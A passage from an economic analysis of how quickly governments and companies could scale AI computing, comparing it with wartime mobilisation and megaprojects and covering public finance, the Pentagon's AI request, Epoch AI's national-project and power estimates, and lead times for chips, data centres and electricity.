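A small base makes rapid growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. NASA's spending began at about 0.1% of GDP and still only doubled in its fastest year. The hyperscalers' capex is rising by about one percentage point of GDP in 2026, already several times faster than spending on either megaproject rose. Only the two war economies increased spending much faster, and they started from shares of GDP comparable to AI's or larger.

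### Idle workers and factories

The United States had a great deal of spare capacity when it began to rearm. According to the figures Tassava uses, about 8.1 million people, or 14.6 percent of the labour force, were unemployed in 1940, and only 670,000 were in 1944. VoxEU gives a 1940 rate of 9.5 percent. Estimates for that year usually differ because some economists count people in government relief jobs as employed.

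Based on Harrison's estimates, American GDP grew by $556 billion in 1990 prices between 1940 and 1944, and military spending by about $656 billion. Extra production was therefore equal to about 85 percent of the increase in military spending, and the rest of the economy's output shrank by only about 11 percent.

Britain's economy had less room to expand. From 1939 to 1943 its GDP rose by $74 billion and its military spending by about $156 billion, so growth covered less than half of the increase. Output for other purposes fell by about a third. Britain also received $13.8 billion of American goods under the Lend-Lease aid programme, so it had to make less itself.

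These calculations probably make the American expansion look easier than it was. Governments controlled prices during the war, so nobody knows exactly how much tanks and bombers were worth relative to ordinary goods, and some economists believe American living standards fell. The unemployed could also have filled less than half of the wartime jobs, including military service. The Independent Institute, a research group, calculates that the unemployed, the armed forces and war-industry workers together made up 17.6 percent of the labour force in fiscal 1940, when nearly all of them were unemployed, and more than 40 percent from 1943 to 1945.

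### Conversion, priorities and finance

Companies were slow to convert their factories to war production. Tassava explains that executives feared losing customers to competitors that kept making civilian goods. In 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed that carmakers build aircraft, but the companies and many officials rejected the idea. The carmakers converted fully only in 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and began contributing heavily to aircraft production in 1943. The government removed the risk of losing customers to rivals by stopping civilian car production by every carmaker.

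Shipbuilding expanded sooner because the government had started preparing earlier. It set up the Maritime Commission in 1936 to revive the industry, which had built only 71 merchant ships since 1930. Yards sponsored by the commission built 106 from 1938 to 1940 and almost as many in 1941 alone. From December 1941 to August 1945, American yards delivered almost 5,600, or about 1,500 a year. That was around 15 times the 1941 rate and followed more than five years of preparation.

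As idle capacity ran out in late 1942, the War Production Board, which oversaw American industry, began allocating scarce steel, aluminium and copper among manufacturers. Tassava's output figures (1939 = 100) show how important this allocation was.

| Year | Aircraft | Munitions | Ships | Aluminium | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 245 | 140 | 159 | 126 | 131 |
| 1941 | 630 | 423 | 375 | 189 | 171 |
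| 1942 | 1,706 | 2,167 | 1,091 | 318 | 190 |
| 1943 | 2,842 | 3,803 | 1,815 | 561 | 202 |
| 1944 | 2,805 | 2,033 | 1,710 | 474 | 197 |

Aircraft production rose 28-fold in four years and munitions production 38-fold, while steel production only doubled. The country made so many more weapons largely by diverting steel from cars, buildings and household goods. This was possible because weapons production had used very little of the country's steel before the war.

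The Manhattan Project got materials more easily. It had access to the highest priority rating, AAA, and needed only a small part of what the country produced. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, against $3.3 trillion for the entire war. Wellerstein cites research showing that it used about 0.9 percent of the country's electricity. The government could give such a small customer priority without much harm to anyone else. AI developers already buy too large a share of the world's advanced chips for the same treatment to help them all.

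The government paid for the war mainly by borrowing. Taxes covered $136.8 billion of the $304 billion total, or 45 percent. The number of people who owed federal tax rose from four million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and the government began withholding income tax from wages. The federal deficit reached 27.5 percent of GDP in 1943. About 85 million Americans bought war bonds, which paid 2.9 percent a year if held for ten years.

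The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept this borrowing cheap by buying enough government debt from 1942 to hold interest rates at 0.375 percent on short-term bills and no more than 2.5 percent on long-term bonds. Cheap borrowing could have driven up prices, so the government also capped most prices and rationed goods such as petrol, tyres, sugar and meat. With less to buy, households saved more and put part of the money into bonds. Inflation averaged 3.5 percent a year under the strictest controls, then reached an annual rate of 28 percent in the six months after they ended.

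### From contracts to deliveries

Orders rose much faster than production. By the usual estimate, the American armed forces placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the United States spent on defence in any single year of the war. Factories could not have filled all these orders on time. In late 1942 Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, persuaded the military to scale back its 1943 plans in what became known as the feasibility dispute. He argued that pursuing production regardless of the consequences would damage the economy's ability to keep producing afterwards.

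The United States built about 25,000 combat aircraft in 1942, 54,000 in 1943 and 74,000 in 1944, according to Harrison. Production rose by more than a third in 1944, even though the military's share of national income did not rise that year. In Britain, the military's share levelled off in 1941, but factories built 72 percent more combat aircraft in 1944 than in 1941. Part of the early money went into plants, tools and training, and output kept rising for years after spending had stopped growing quickly.

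### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI investment is already larger, relative to the economy, than either megaproject was. AI-related investment inside the United States alone was 0.8 percent of GDP in early 2026, double the Manhattan Project's peak share and equal to NASA's. A programme as large relative to GDP as the Manhattan Project in its peak year would cost about $128 billion today, which would add only 18 percent to the hyperscalers' $725 billion. One the size of NASA in 1966 would add 35 percent.

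The same $128 billion would make a much larger difference if it were spent on a single training system. At the prices paid for OpenAI's Abilene site, it would buy a system four or five times as large as Abilene. Spending 1 percent of GDP, the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's entire cost, would buy one 11 to 13 times as large.

A tenfold rise in total AI investment would need something like a war economy, and the American economy of 1940 had advantages that chipmaking lacks. A car factory could switch to making aircraft parts or tanks after months of retooling, but no factory outside the chip industry can switch to making advanced chips, and a new chip plant takes years to build. Demand for AI computing also exceeds supply, so there is little idle capacity.

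A government could still redirect what existing factories make, as the War Production Board did with steel. The most that redirection alone can achieve is

largest possible multiple = 1 ÷ share of suitable output already used for the purpose

When weapons took 2 percent of a material, the government could in theory have given weapons makers 50 times as much of it without producing any more. If AI already took half the output of the factories able to make its chips, redirecting the rest from phones and personal computers could only double the supply of AI chips. A government can therefore add less by redirecting output as AI attracts more ordinary investment.

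Moving finished AI chips from other owners to a single project would give that project more computing power without increasing the total. Epoch AI estimates that bringing America's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now. The US government can also put its orders ahead of other customers' under the Defense Production Act, which it used more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

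That law cannot compel a factory in another country. Foreign suppliers mattered a great deal in the Second World War too. Harrison blames Italy's weak mobilisation and Japan's slow mobilisation largely on the loss of imported fuel and materials. Italy never devoted more than 23 percent of its national income to the war, and Japan's share rose only from 22 to 33 percent between 1939 and 1942, despite its government's intense efforts. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Epoch AI notes that a conflict over the island could prompt a national AI project, but it would also make the chips harder to get.

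## How much governments could spend on AI, and how soon

A rich government could pay for an AI project larger than anything one company has attempted. How soon it could do so depends on how much it can tax or borrow, how fast its legislature can authorise the money, and how fast its agencies can sign contracts and pay. For the United States, borrowing is the easiest of these, at least for a programme costing 1 or 2 percent of GDP. But its largest request for AI computing so far, $46 billion for the Pentagon, had been pending in Congress for most of 2026.

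### What governments can borrow

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects a federal deficit of $1.85 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts net interest at just over $1 trillion, more than the $885 billion for defence. CBO expects the debt to reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946.

The table compares the United States with China and the 27 members of the European Union. The Chinese and European figures are approximate and come from the International Monetary Fund and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

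| | Deficit, share of GDP | Government debt, share of GDP | Interest, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal, 2026 | 5.8% | 101% | 3.3% |
| China, all levels of government, 2024 | about 7% | about 88% | about 1% |
| EU members combined, 2024 | about 3% | about 81% | about 2% |

An AI programme costing 1 percent of GDP, or $320 billion a year, would raise the American deficit by about a sixth. The deficit has grown by much more before, rising from just under 5 percent of GDP in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2020 as the government borrowed to get households and companies through the pandemic. A ten-point rise today would be $3.2 trillion. If all of it went to AI and companies spent as planned, total investment would be 5.4 times the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex.

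Borrowing on that scale would be harder now than in 2020, when interest rates were near zero and the Federal Reserve bought much of the new debt. *CBO February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, cites a CBO forecast that ten-year bonds would yield 4.1 percent in 2026, but they yielded 4.92 percent in late November. If that gap lasted and came to apply to the whole $32 trillion debt, it would add about $260 billion a year in interest, as much as an AI programme the size of NASA at its peak would cost.

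Bond investors can turn against a government quickly, as they did in Britain in 2022. On September 23, the finance minister announced £45 billion a year of tax cuts, about 1.8 percent of GDP, without saying how he would pay for them or publishing an independent forecast. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose from about 3.8 percent to 5 percent within a week. Pension funds that had made leveraged investments in the bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on September 28, and the government dropped most of the tax cuts in October.

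The comparison is imperfect because the British tax cuts were permanent, while a data centre is a one-off purchase. American government bonds also have far more buyers than British ones. Still, a government that announced $500 billion a year for AI with no plan to pay for it could face higher interest rates before it had bought many chips.

China can borrow more easily than you would expect from its debt, because state-owned banks buy most of its bonds and rules on moving money abroad keep savings at home. Its local governments have less room to borrow, and including the debts of companies they own brings total government debt well above 100 percent of GDP. The EU has the lowest debt of the three but no treasury that can draw freely on its members' taxes. Its common budget is only about 1 percent of their income, and any large new borrowing needs every member's approval. EU leaders agreed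 on a €750 billion pandemic recovery fund in July 2020, and the first payments went out in August 2021.

### From a proposal to a payment

Three American programmes show how widely the delay between a proposal and its first payments can vary.

The fastest was the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law. Senate Republicans introduced the text on March 19, 2020. Both chambers passed it within eight days, and President Trump signed it on March 27. Three weeks later, the tax agency had sent about 88 million payments worth nearly $160 billion.

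Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine programme, on May 15, 2020. Six days later, the US government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion. It could act quickly because Congress had already approved pandemic money and officials were already talking to manufacturers. In July, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. The first Americans outside clinical trials got vaccinated on December 14.

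Grants for chip factories took much longer. Senators proposed them in June 2020, and Congress created the programme in January 2021 but gave it no money. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, supplied $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories. The Commerce Department completed its first award in September 2024 and its award to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, in November.

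| | CARES Act payments | Operation Warp Speed | CHIPS Act grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal or announcement | March 19, 2020 | May 15, 2020 | June 2020 |
| Law providing the money | March 27, 2020 | Mostly passed before the announcement | August 9, 2022 |
| First money or major contract | Mid-April 2020 | May 21, 2020 | First completed award in September 2024 |
| Time from proposal | About four weeks | Six days | More than four years |

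The tax agency could pay people quickly because it already had many of their bank details and a fixed formula determined what each person was owed. The Commerce Department first had to hire staff and write rules, then judge whether each factory made commercial sense, negotiate terms and review environmental effects. After making an award, it paid the company in stages as it met construction targets.

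A government could sign contracts for AI computing within weeks, as Warp Speed did, if it rented capacity or ordered chips from companies that already sell them. If it built its own data centres, it would face many of the same delays as the chip grants.

Agencies would also need people to manage such large purchases. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 includes $285.6 billion for all weapons procurement, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. An AI programme at 1 percent of GDP would cost more than that.

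### The Pentagon's request

The Pentagon's request for AI computing has moved through the political process at an ordinary pace. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Trump said on January 7, 2026, that he wanted $1.5 trillion for defence in the 2027 fiscal year. About $350 billion of that depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. MeriTalk reports that the $350 billion included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

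Some accounts give smaller sums, probably because they cover parts of the same request. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and the first chips to fill them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covers a single budget line, which had no money in the regular budget.

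By June, two senior Republican senators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted the bill would pass (Insinna 2026, *'Not an option'*). In November, Senate majority leader John Thune still called it an "open question" (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Later that month, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending panel, declared the reconciliation plan dead. He expected Congress to finish the defence budget in 2027, after Democrats take control on January 3, according to a Breaking Defense report copied on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page.

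Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their regular defence bill. MeriTalk reports that the money would go to areas including missile defence, drones and munitions, but does not mention AI infrastructure. The full Senate had not passed the bill.

Eleven months after Trump's announcement, the Pentagon still had none of the $46 billion. The full sum would buy one or two sites like Abilene and equal only 6 percent of the hyperscalers' capex for 2026. The delay is weak evidence of how fast Congress would act in an emergency, because Congress didn't think that a rival was about to win or that the money had to arrive that month. But it does show that a president's announcement doesn't guarantee the money, even when his party controls Congress.

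### What the new American initiatives pay for

The initiatives that the White House announced in September and October 2026 carry almost no new federal money.

| Initiative | Date | Federal money attached |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | None announced |
| Executive Order 14434 | September 29 | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | None announced |
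| Genesis Mission summit | October 8 | Just over $100 million |

Companies agreed to voluntary standards and independent auditors under the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The executive order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

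Trump named no budget for the Super Intelligence Force in the announcement published in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also recommend ways for the government to respond to AI incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its report could lead to a request for money, which Congress would have to approve.

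The Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research at national laboratories, has funding. The order that created it made the energy secretary's work on its computing platform "subject to available appropriations" (White House, 2025), because a president cannot create money by order. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Some of this money was probably moved from other science, since total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

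Companies made most of the pledges at the October summit. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) puts them at more than $2.4 billion. Nvidia alone promised $1 billion over five years, according to *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026). The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation planned to add just over $100 million, according to Axios reporting relayed in 72news.ru's *Белый дом объявил о более чем 1 млрд долларов для миссии Genesis* (2026).

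The tax code may already support AI investment more than any of these programmes does. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. If 70 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex is in the United States and 60 percent of that buys computing equipment, the deduction could cover about $300 billion. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, companies could postpone up to about $50 billion of tax compared with ordinary five-year depreciation. They would pay much of it later, and companies with too little taxable profit would benefit less.

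The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first, lend to manufacturers, or promise to buy their output. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, a rule that Trump revoked in 2025. But the act doesn't fund chip purchases, so a president who wanted to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth would still need Congress to approve the money.

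### China, Europe and the Gulf

China invests in technology through state funds, which buy shares in companies and are meant to attract other investors. The third phase of its national chip fund, created in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. Officials also announced a venture fund that they hoped would raise almost 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. As with the European and Korean pledges, it is hard to tell from these totals how much money reaches companies in any one year.

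Bank of America's estimate of yearly spending is more useful. In 2025 it expected Chinese capital spending on AI of up to 700 billion yuan, including as much as 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) from government. The government's part would be about 0.3 percent of China's GDP, so China could afford to increase public spending on AI several times over. But American export controls limit which foreign chips it could buy, and Chinese factories cannot yet make advanced chips in comparable numbers.

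The EU has promised less public money for computing. The €20 billion it set aside for very large computing centres is less than the cost of the Abilene site alone, and national governments and private investors would have to pay for most of each centre. There was no shortage of willing hosts, as companies and governments had submitted 76 expressions of interest by June 2025.

Gulf governments can move faster because their sovereign wealth funds, which invest the state's oil income, don't need a parliament to approve each deal. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a partner in Stargate, and Emirati companies are developing a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's main fund started an AI company, Humain, in 2025. Together the Gulf's funds hold at least $4 trillion. Moving a tenth of that into AI in a year would provide $400 billion, more than any government programme now planned. The funds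 would have to sell other investments, and they need American approval to import the most advanced chips.

### A national project on paper

Epoch AI published its study of an American "AI Manhattan Project" in July 2025. Its first estimate assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year, NASA's peak share of GDP, for three years. The calculation multiplies that money by the computing it would buy:

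| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of spending, with chips getting 30% cheaper to compute on each year | $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | Worth $974 billion at first-year prices |
| Share left for hardware | 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Speed that a dollar buys | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| A run of 100 days | 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at full speed |
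| Share of full speed achieved | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Doubling from simpler 8-bit arithmetic | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 1.3 in the first row means that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. The system would equal about 17 million H100s, and the training run would be about 5,700 times as large as GPT-4's.

The second estimate starts from chips that companies would buy anyway. Epoch AI valued the AI training hardware in the United States at $99 billion in 2025 and expected companies to add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, that would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100). The study gives a 100-day run on all of them as 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although its headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹. With the 40 percent and the doubling used in the first estimate, the result is

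27 million × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The chips would have to run at 64 percent of full speed to reach 3 × 10²⁹, so the headline figure is better.

The estimate of 27 million chips now looks low. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, suppliers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If 70 percent were in the United States, the country already had about 14 million, and slightly less than doubling that stock in two years would bring it to 27 million. Capex is rising 77 percent in 2026 alone, so the country will probably reach that number sooner.

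Buying new chips looks less attractive than it did in 2025. If Congress approved the same programme now and spending ran from 2027 to 2029, cheaper computing and a larger GDP would raise the result to about 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029. But if the largest private system kept growing 3.55-fold a year from Abilene's 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would reach about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029 without public money. A national project would get well ahead only by pooling private chips, spending much more, or continuing after private investment slowed.

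Pooling might even be cheaper. The hardware in Epoch AI's second estimate would have cost almost $800 billion, so by the one-tenth rule a 100-day run would use up about $80 billion of its value. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and companies would ask for more than $80 billion because they would lose over three months of sales.

### The power estimate

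Epoch AI puts the power needed for the 27 million H100-equivalents at 7.4 gigawatts, but that is probably about half the real requirement.

The study starts from a server with eight H100s, rated at a maximum of 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. It adds 10 percent for cooling and other losses and assumes that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If all 27 million were actual H100s, they would need about 38 gigawatts. Multiplying by 0.4 for utilisation reduces this to 15 gigawatts. To bring the total down to 7.4 gigawatts, the average chip would then have to be about twice as efficient as an H100, which takes roughly two years of improvement. Without the 0.4, it would take nearly five years of improvement, which is implausible for a stock that companies bought over about four years. The estimate therefore appears to assume that chips doing 40 percent of their maximum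 arithmetic draw 40 percent of their maximum power. If they drew full power, the total would be 18.5 gigawatts.

A chip's power use doesn't fall in proportion to its utilisation. Utilisation is the useful arithmetic a chip does as a share of its theoretical maximum, and a chip that falls short is usually still moving data or waiting briefly for other chips. The rest of the server also keeps running. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, so eight of them account for only 5,600 of the server's rated 10,200 watts. Even if the chips' power fell to 40 percent of their rating and nothing else changed, the server would still draw 67 percent of its own.

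| Assumed power draw during training | Power for 27 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 40% of the server's rating, as Epoch AI appears to assume | 7.4 GW |
| 67%, if only the chips use less power | 12.4 GW |
| 82%, the highest draw measured in one test | 15.2 GW |
| 100% | 18.5 GW |

The 82 percent figure comes from a 2024 test at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where researchers trained models on an eight-H100 server and measured a maximum power draw of about 8,400 watts. One server is a small sample, but about 15 gigawatts is a more reasonable estimate than 7.4 gigawatts. Buildings and grid connections also must be sized for peak power draw rather than the average.

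The difference matters because Epoch AI thought the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power planned for 2027 could supply the whole project, but that would cover less than 60 percent of 15.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI also considered expanding a planned data centre at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, using power from nearby plants. At 7.4 gigawatts, this would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. At 15.2 gigawatts, it would take about 8 percent or 22 percent.

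A project spending $244 billion a year could easily afford the power stations it needed. At the study's price of about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts of generating capacity, 15.2 gigawatts would cost about $16 billion. But an organisation that wants new power stations has to plan three to five years ahead, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. This lead time would matter most if all the chips had to be in one place, since chips in existing data centres already have power.

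### Whether public money would add to private spending

In the Second World War, the American government paid for weapons that no private customer was trying to buy. AI companies, by contrast, already want more chips than suppliers can deliver, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capex at almost $1 trillion a year. The government would be competing with them:

increase in AI investment = public spending − private spending that it displaces

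A programme of NASA's peak size would now cost about $256 billion a year. If chipmakers and builders could deliver only $50 billion more equipment that year, at today's prices, than companies had already ordered, about four-fifths of the public money would raise prices or take equipment from private buyers. If they could deliver $256 billion more, all of the public money could buy additional equipment. The actual extra supply is somewhere between these two amounts and should rise over time as suppliers expand.

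Companies might also invest less if they expected the government to take over their data centres or give a competitor free computing. But fear of losing government contracts might make them build sooner. There is no close precedent, since in 1942 there was no private investment in atomic bombs for the government to discourage.

Public money would add most if it paid for things companies are slow to build, such as power lines and chip factories, or if it arrived when lenders had lost confidence. A government could then guarantee companies' debts instead of buying chips itself. American budget rules count only the expected loss on a loan guarantee as spending. If the expected loss were 10%, the $46 billion the Pentagon requested could support $460 billion of loans.

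This is probably the quickest way for a government to raise AI investment by hundreds of billions of dollars, because companies could keep using their own suppliers and staff. It would still need legal authority, and taxpayers would bear the losses if AI revenue fell short of expectations. OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop in November 2025, but the company quickly withdrew the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

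## How long it takes to turn money into computing power

An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, published in August 2026, suggested that a lack of money was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier computing. A developer that has the money still has to wait for builders, power companies and chip factories. The lead time runs from the decision to spend until the computing capacity it buys is working.

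Larger orders take longer because they depend on earlier stages of the supply chain. A developer that wants 1,000 chips for a month can rent ones already running in a data centre. A developer that wants a million needs newly made chips, a campus to put them in and as much electricity as a city uses. If several developers want ten million each, chipmakers need new factories, and the machines for those factories take more than a year to arrive. The table gives the lead time Epoch AI estimated in 2025 for each scale and adds the main obstacle in 2026.

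| What has to happen | Developer's investment in computing | Estimated lead time | Main obstacle in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Near zero | Other customers are using them |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Memory |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years | Connecting the power |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Turbines, transformers and grid approval |
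| Upgrade a chip plant | About $30 billion | About 2 years | Factory space and machines |
| Build a new advanced chip plant | About $300 billion | 4–5 years | Construction and permits |

The stages can overlap. A developer can order chips while builders are still putting up the walls, so a project takes about as long as its slowest stage, not as long as all the stages added together.

### Renting, buying and building

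Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time, and Google Cloud accepts some reservations with only six hours' notice. With 1,000 H100s for two months, a developer could do a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several hundred times as much. A developer can occasionally rent far more chips if the owner of a large site doesn't plan to use it for its own work. Anthropic, for example, now uses the first Colossus data centre, which belongs to SpaceX.

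Buying tens of thousands of chips usually takes tens of weeks. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 older Nvidia chips to its research supercomputer. A new customer in 2026 may wait longer than six months, because larger companies have already signed contracts for much of the memory the chips need.

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt data centres in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the full range in Epoch AI's data as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that builders have begun clearing land. It doesn't count the months that a company deciding to build today would first have to spend finding a site, negotiating with the power company and raising money.

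The dates for future sites are also uncertain. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, about three years after work began. Meta's lease doesn't start until 2029, so the 2028 date could still slip.

### Colossus

In 2024, xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI says a site of that size usually takes one to two years, so Colossus is the best evidence that a determined company can shorten lead times.

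xAI moved into an empty appliance factory in Memphis that already had much of what normally takes a year to put in place, including walls, a roof and industrial utility connections. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need any. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, ten months after the data centre opened.

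The chips were also easier to get than they would be for a larger project. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so xAI needed only 5 to 10 percent of the year's supply. Nvidia could prioritize one customer of that size, but not ten.

The second Colossus site took longer. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that xAI bought an existing warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reported that more than a gigawatt would follow by the end of that quarter. It also reported criticism that xAI had got around permitting rules by buying energy infrastructure across the state line in Mississippi.

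Epoch AI's later records show slower progress. They list no working chips at the site on September 8, 2025, the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by mid-October, and 560,000 the following April. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected 1.1 million by July, though its earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected 1.4 million for 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the power available to the site's computers at 946 megawatts. That figure excludes cooling, so the site had probably reached a gigawatt by then, but about a year later than the press had expected.

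xAI needed four months for its first 100,000 chips. A site with 11 times as much computing power took about 16 months from the purchase of the warehouse. Both lead times were well below the usual ones, but the larger site still took about a year longer.

### Electricity

Power plants cost little compared with the chips they supply. In its 2024 study of the limits to growth, Epoch AI calculated that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 watts, including its supporting equipment, which works out to about $17,000 per kilowatt. A gas power plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, around 5 percent as much. An AI developer could therefore pay double for a power plant and add only about 5 percent to the combined cost of the plant and chips.

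Doubling the spending on a power plant doesn't halve the time it takes to bring it online. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new American power stations recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid. New transmission lines typically took about ten years, and transformers took up to two.

Equipment has become harder to get since then. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots. It planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, so a new customer would wait about four years. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner, but their electricity usually costs more.

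Permission can take even longer to get than equipment. Developers chose Texas partly because it had plenty of natural gas and less red tape, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By late July 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), about 90 percent of it for data centres. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) compares these requests with the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts.

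Developers will never build most of these projects. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million per gigawatt, to enter ERCOT's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost an estimated $35 billion. A developer could therefore hold a place in the queue for less than 0.2 percent of the cost of building the data centre.

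On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and halted approvals until it was finished. The research firm BNEF warned that this could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In September Abbott also paused environmental permits. State regulators began issuing them again in November, after he had lost his bid for re-election (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

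Four months after the order, ERCOT was still finishing the audit. It planned to report by December 10 and discuss the results with regulators a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The delay may continue after the audit, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office.

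Some developers can avoid the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not cover sites that generate all their own electricity, or sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. But developers that generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection usually have to wait for gas turbines. Developers can also build in other states, though New York introduced its own year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

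A sudden increase in AI budgets would probably slow approvals, because the same engineers would have more applications to study and local opponents would have more projects to fight. The Texas pause mainly affects sites that would have opened in later years, since data centres that already have a connection can keep running.

### Memory, packaging and chip plants

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive form of the DRAM used in ordinary computers. TSMC makes most of the processors, and a step called advanced packaging joins them to the memory. A shortage of processors, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

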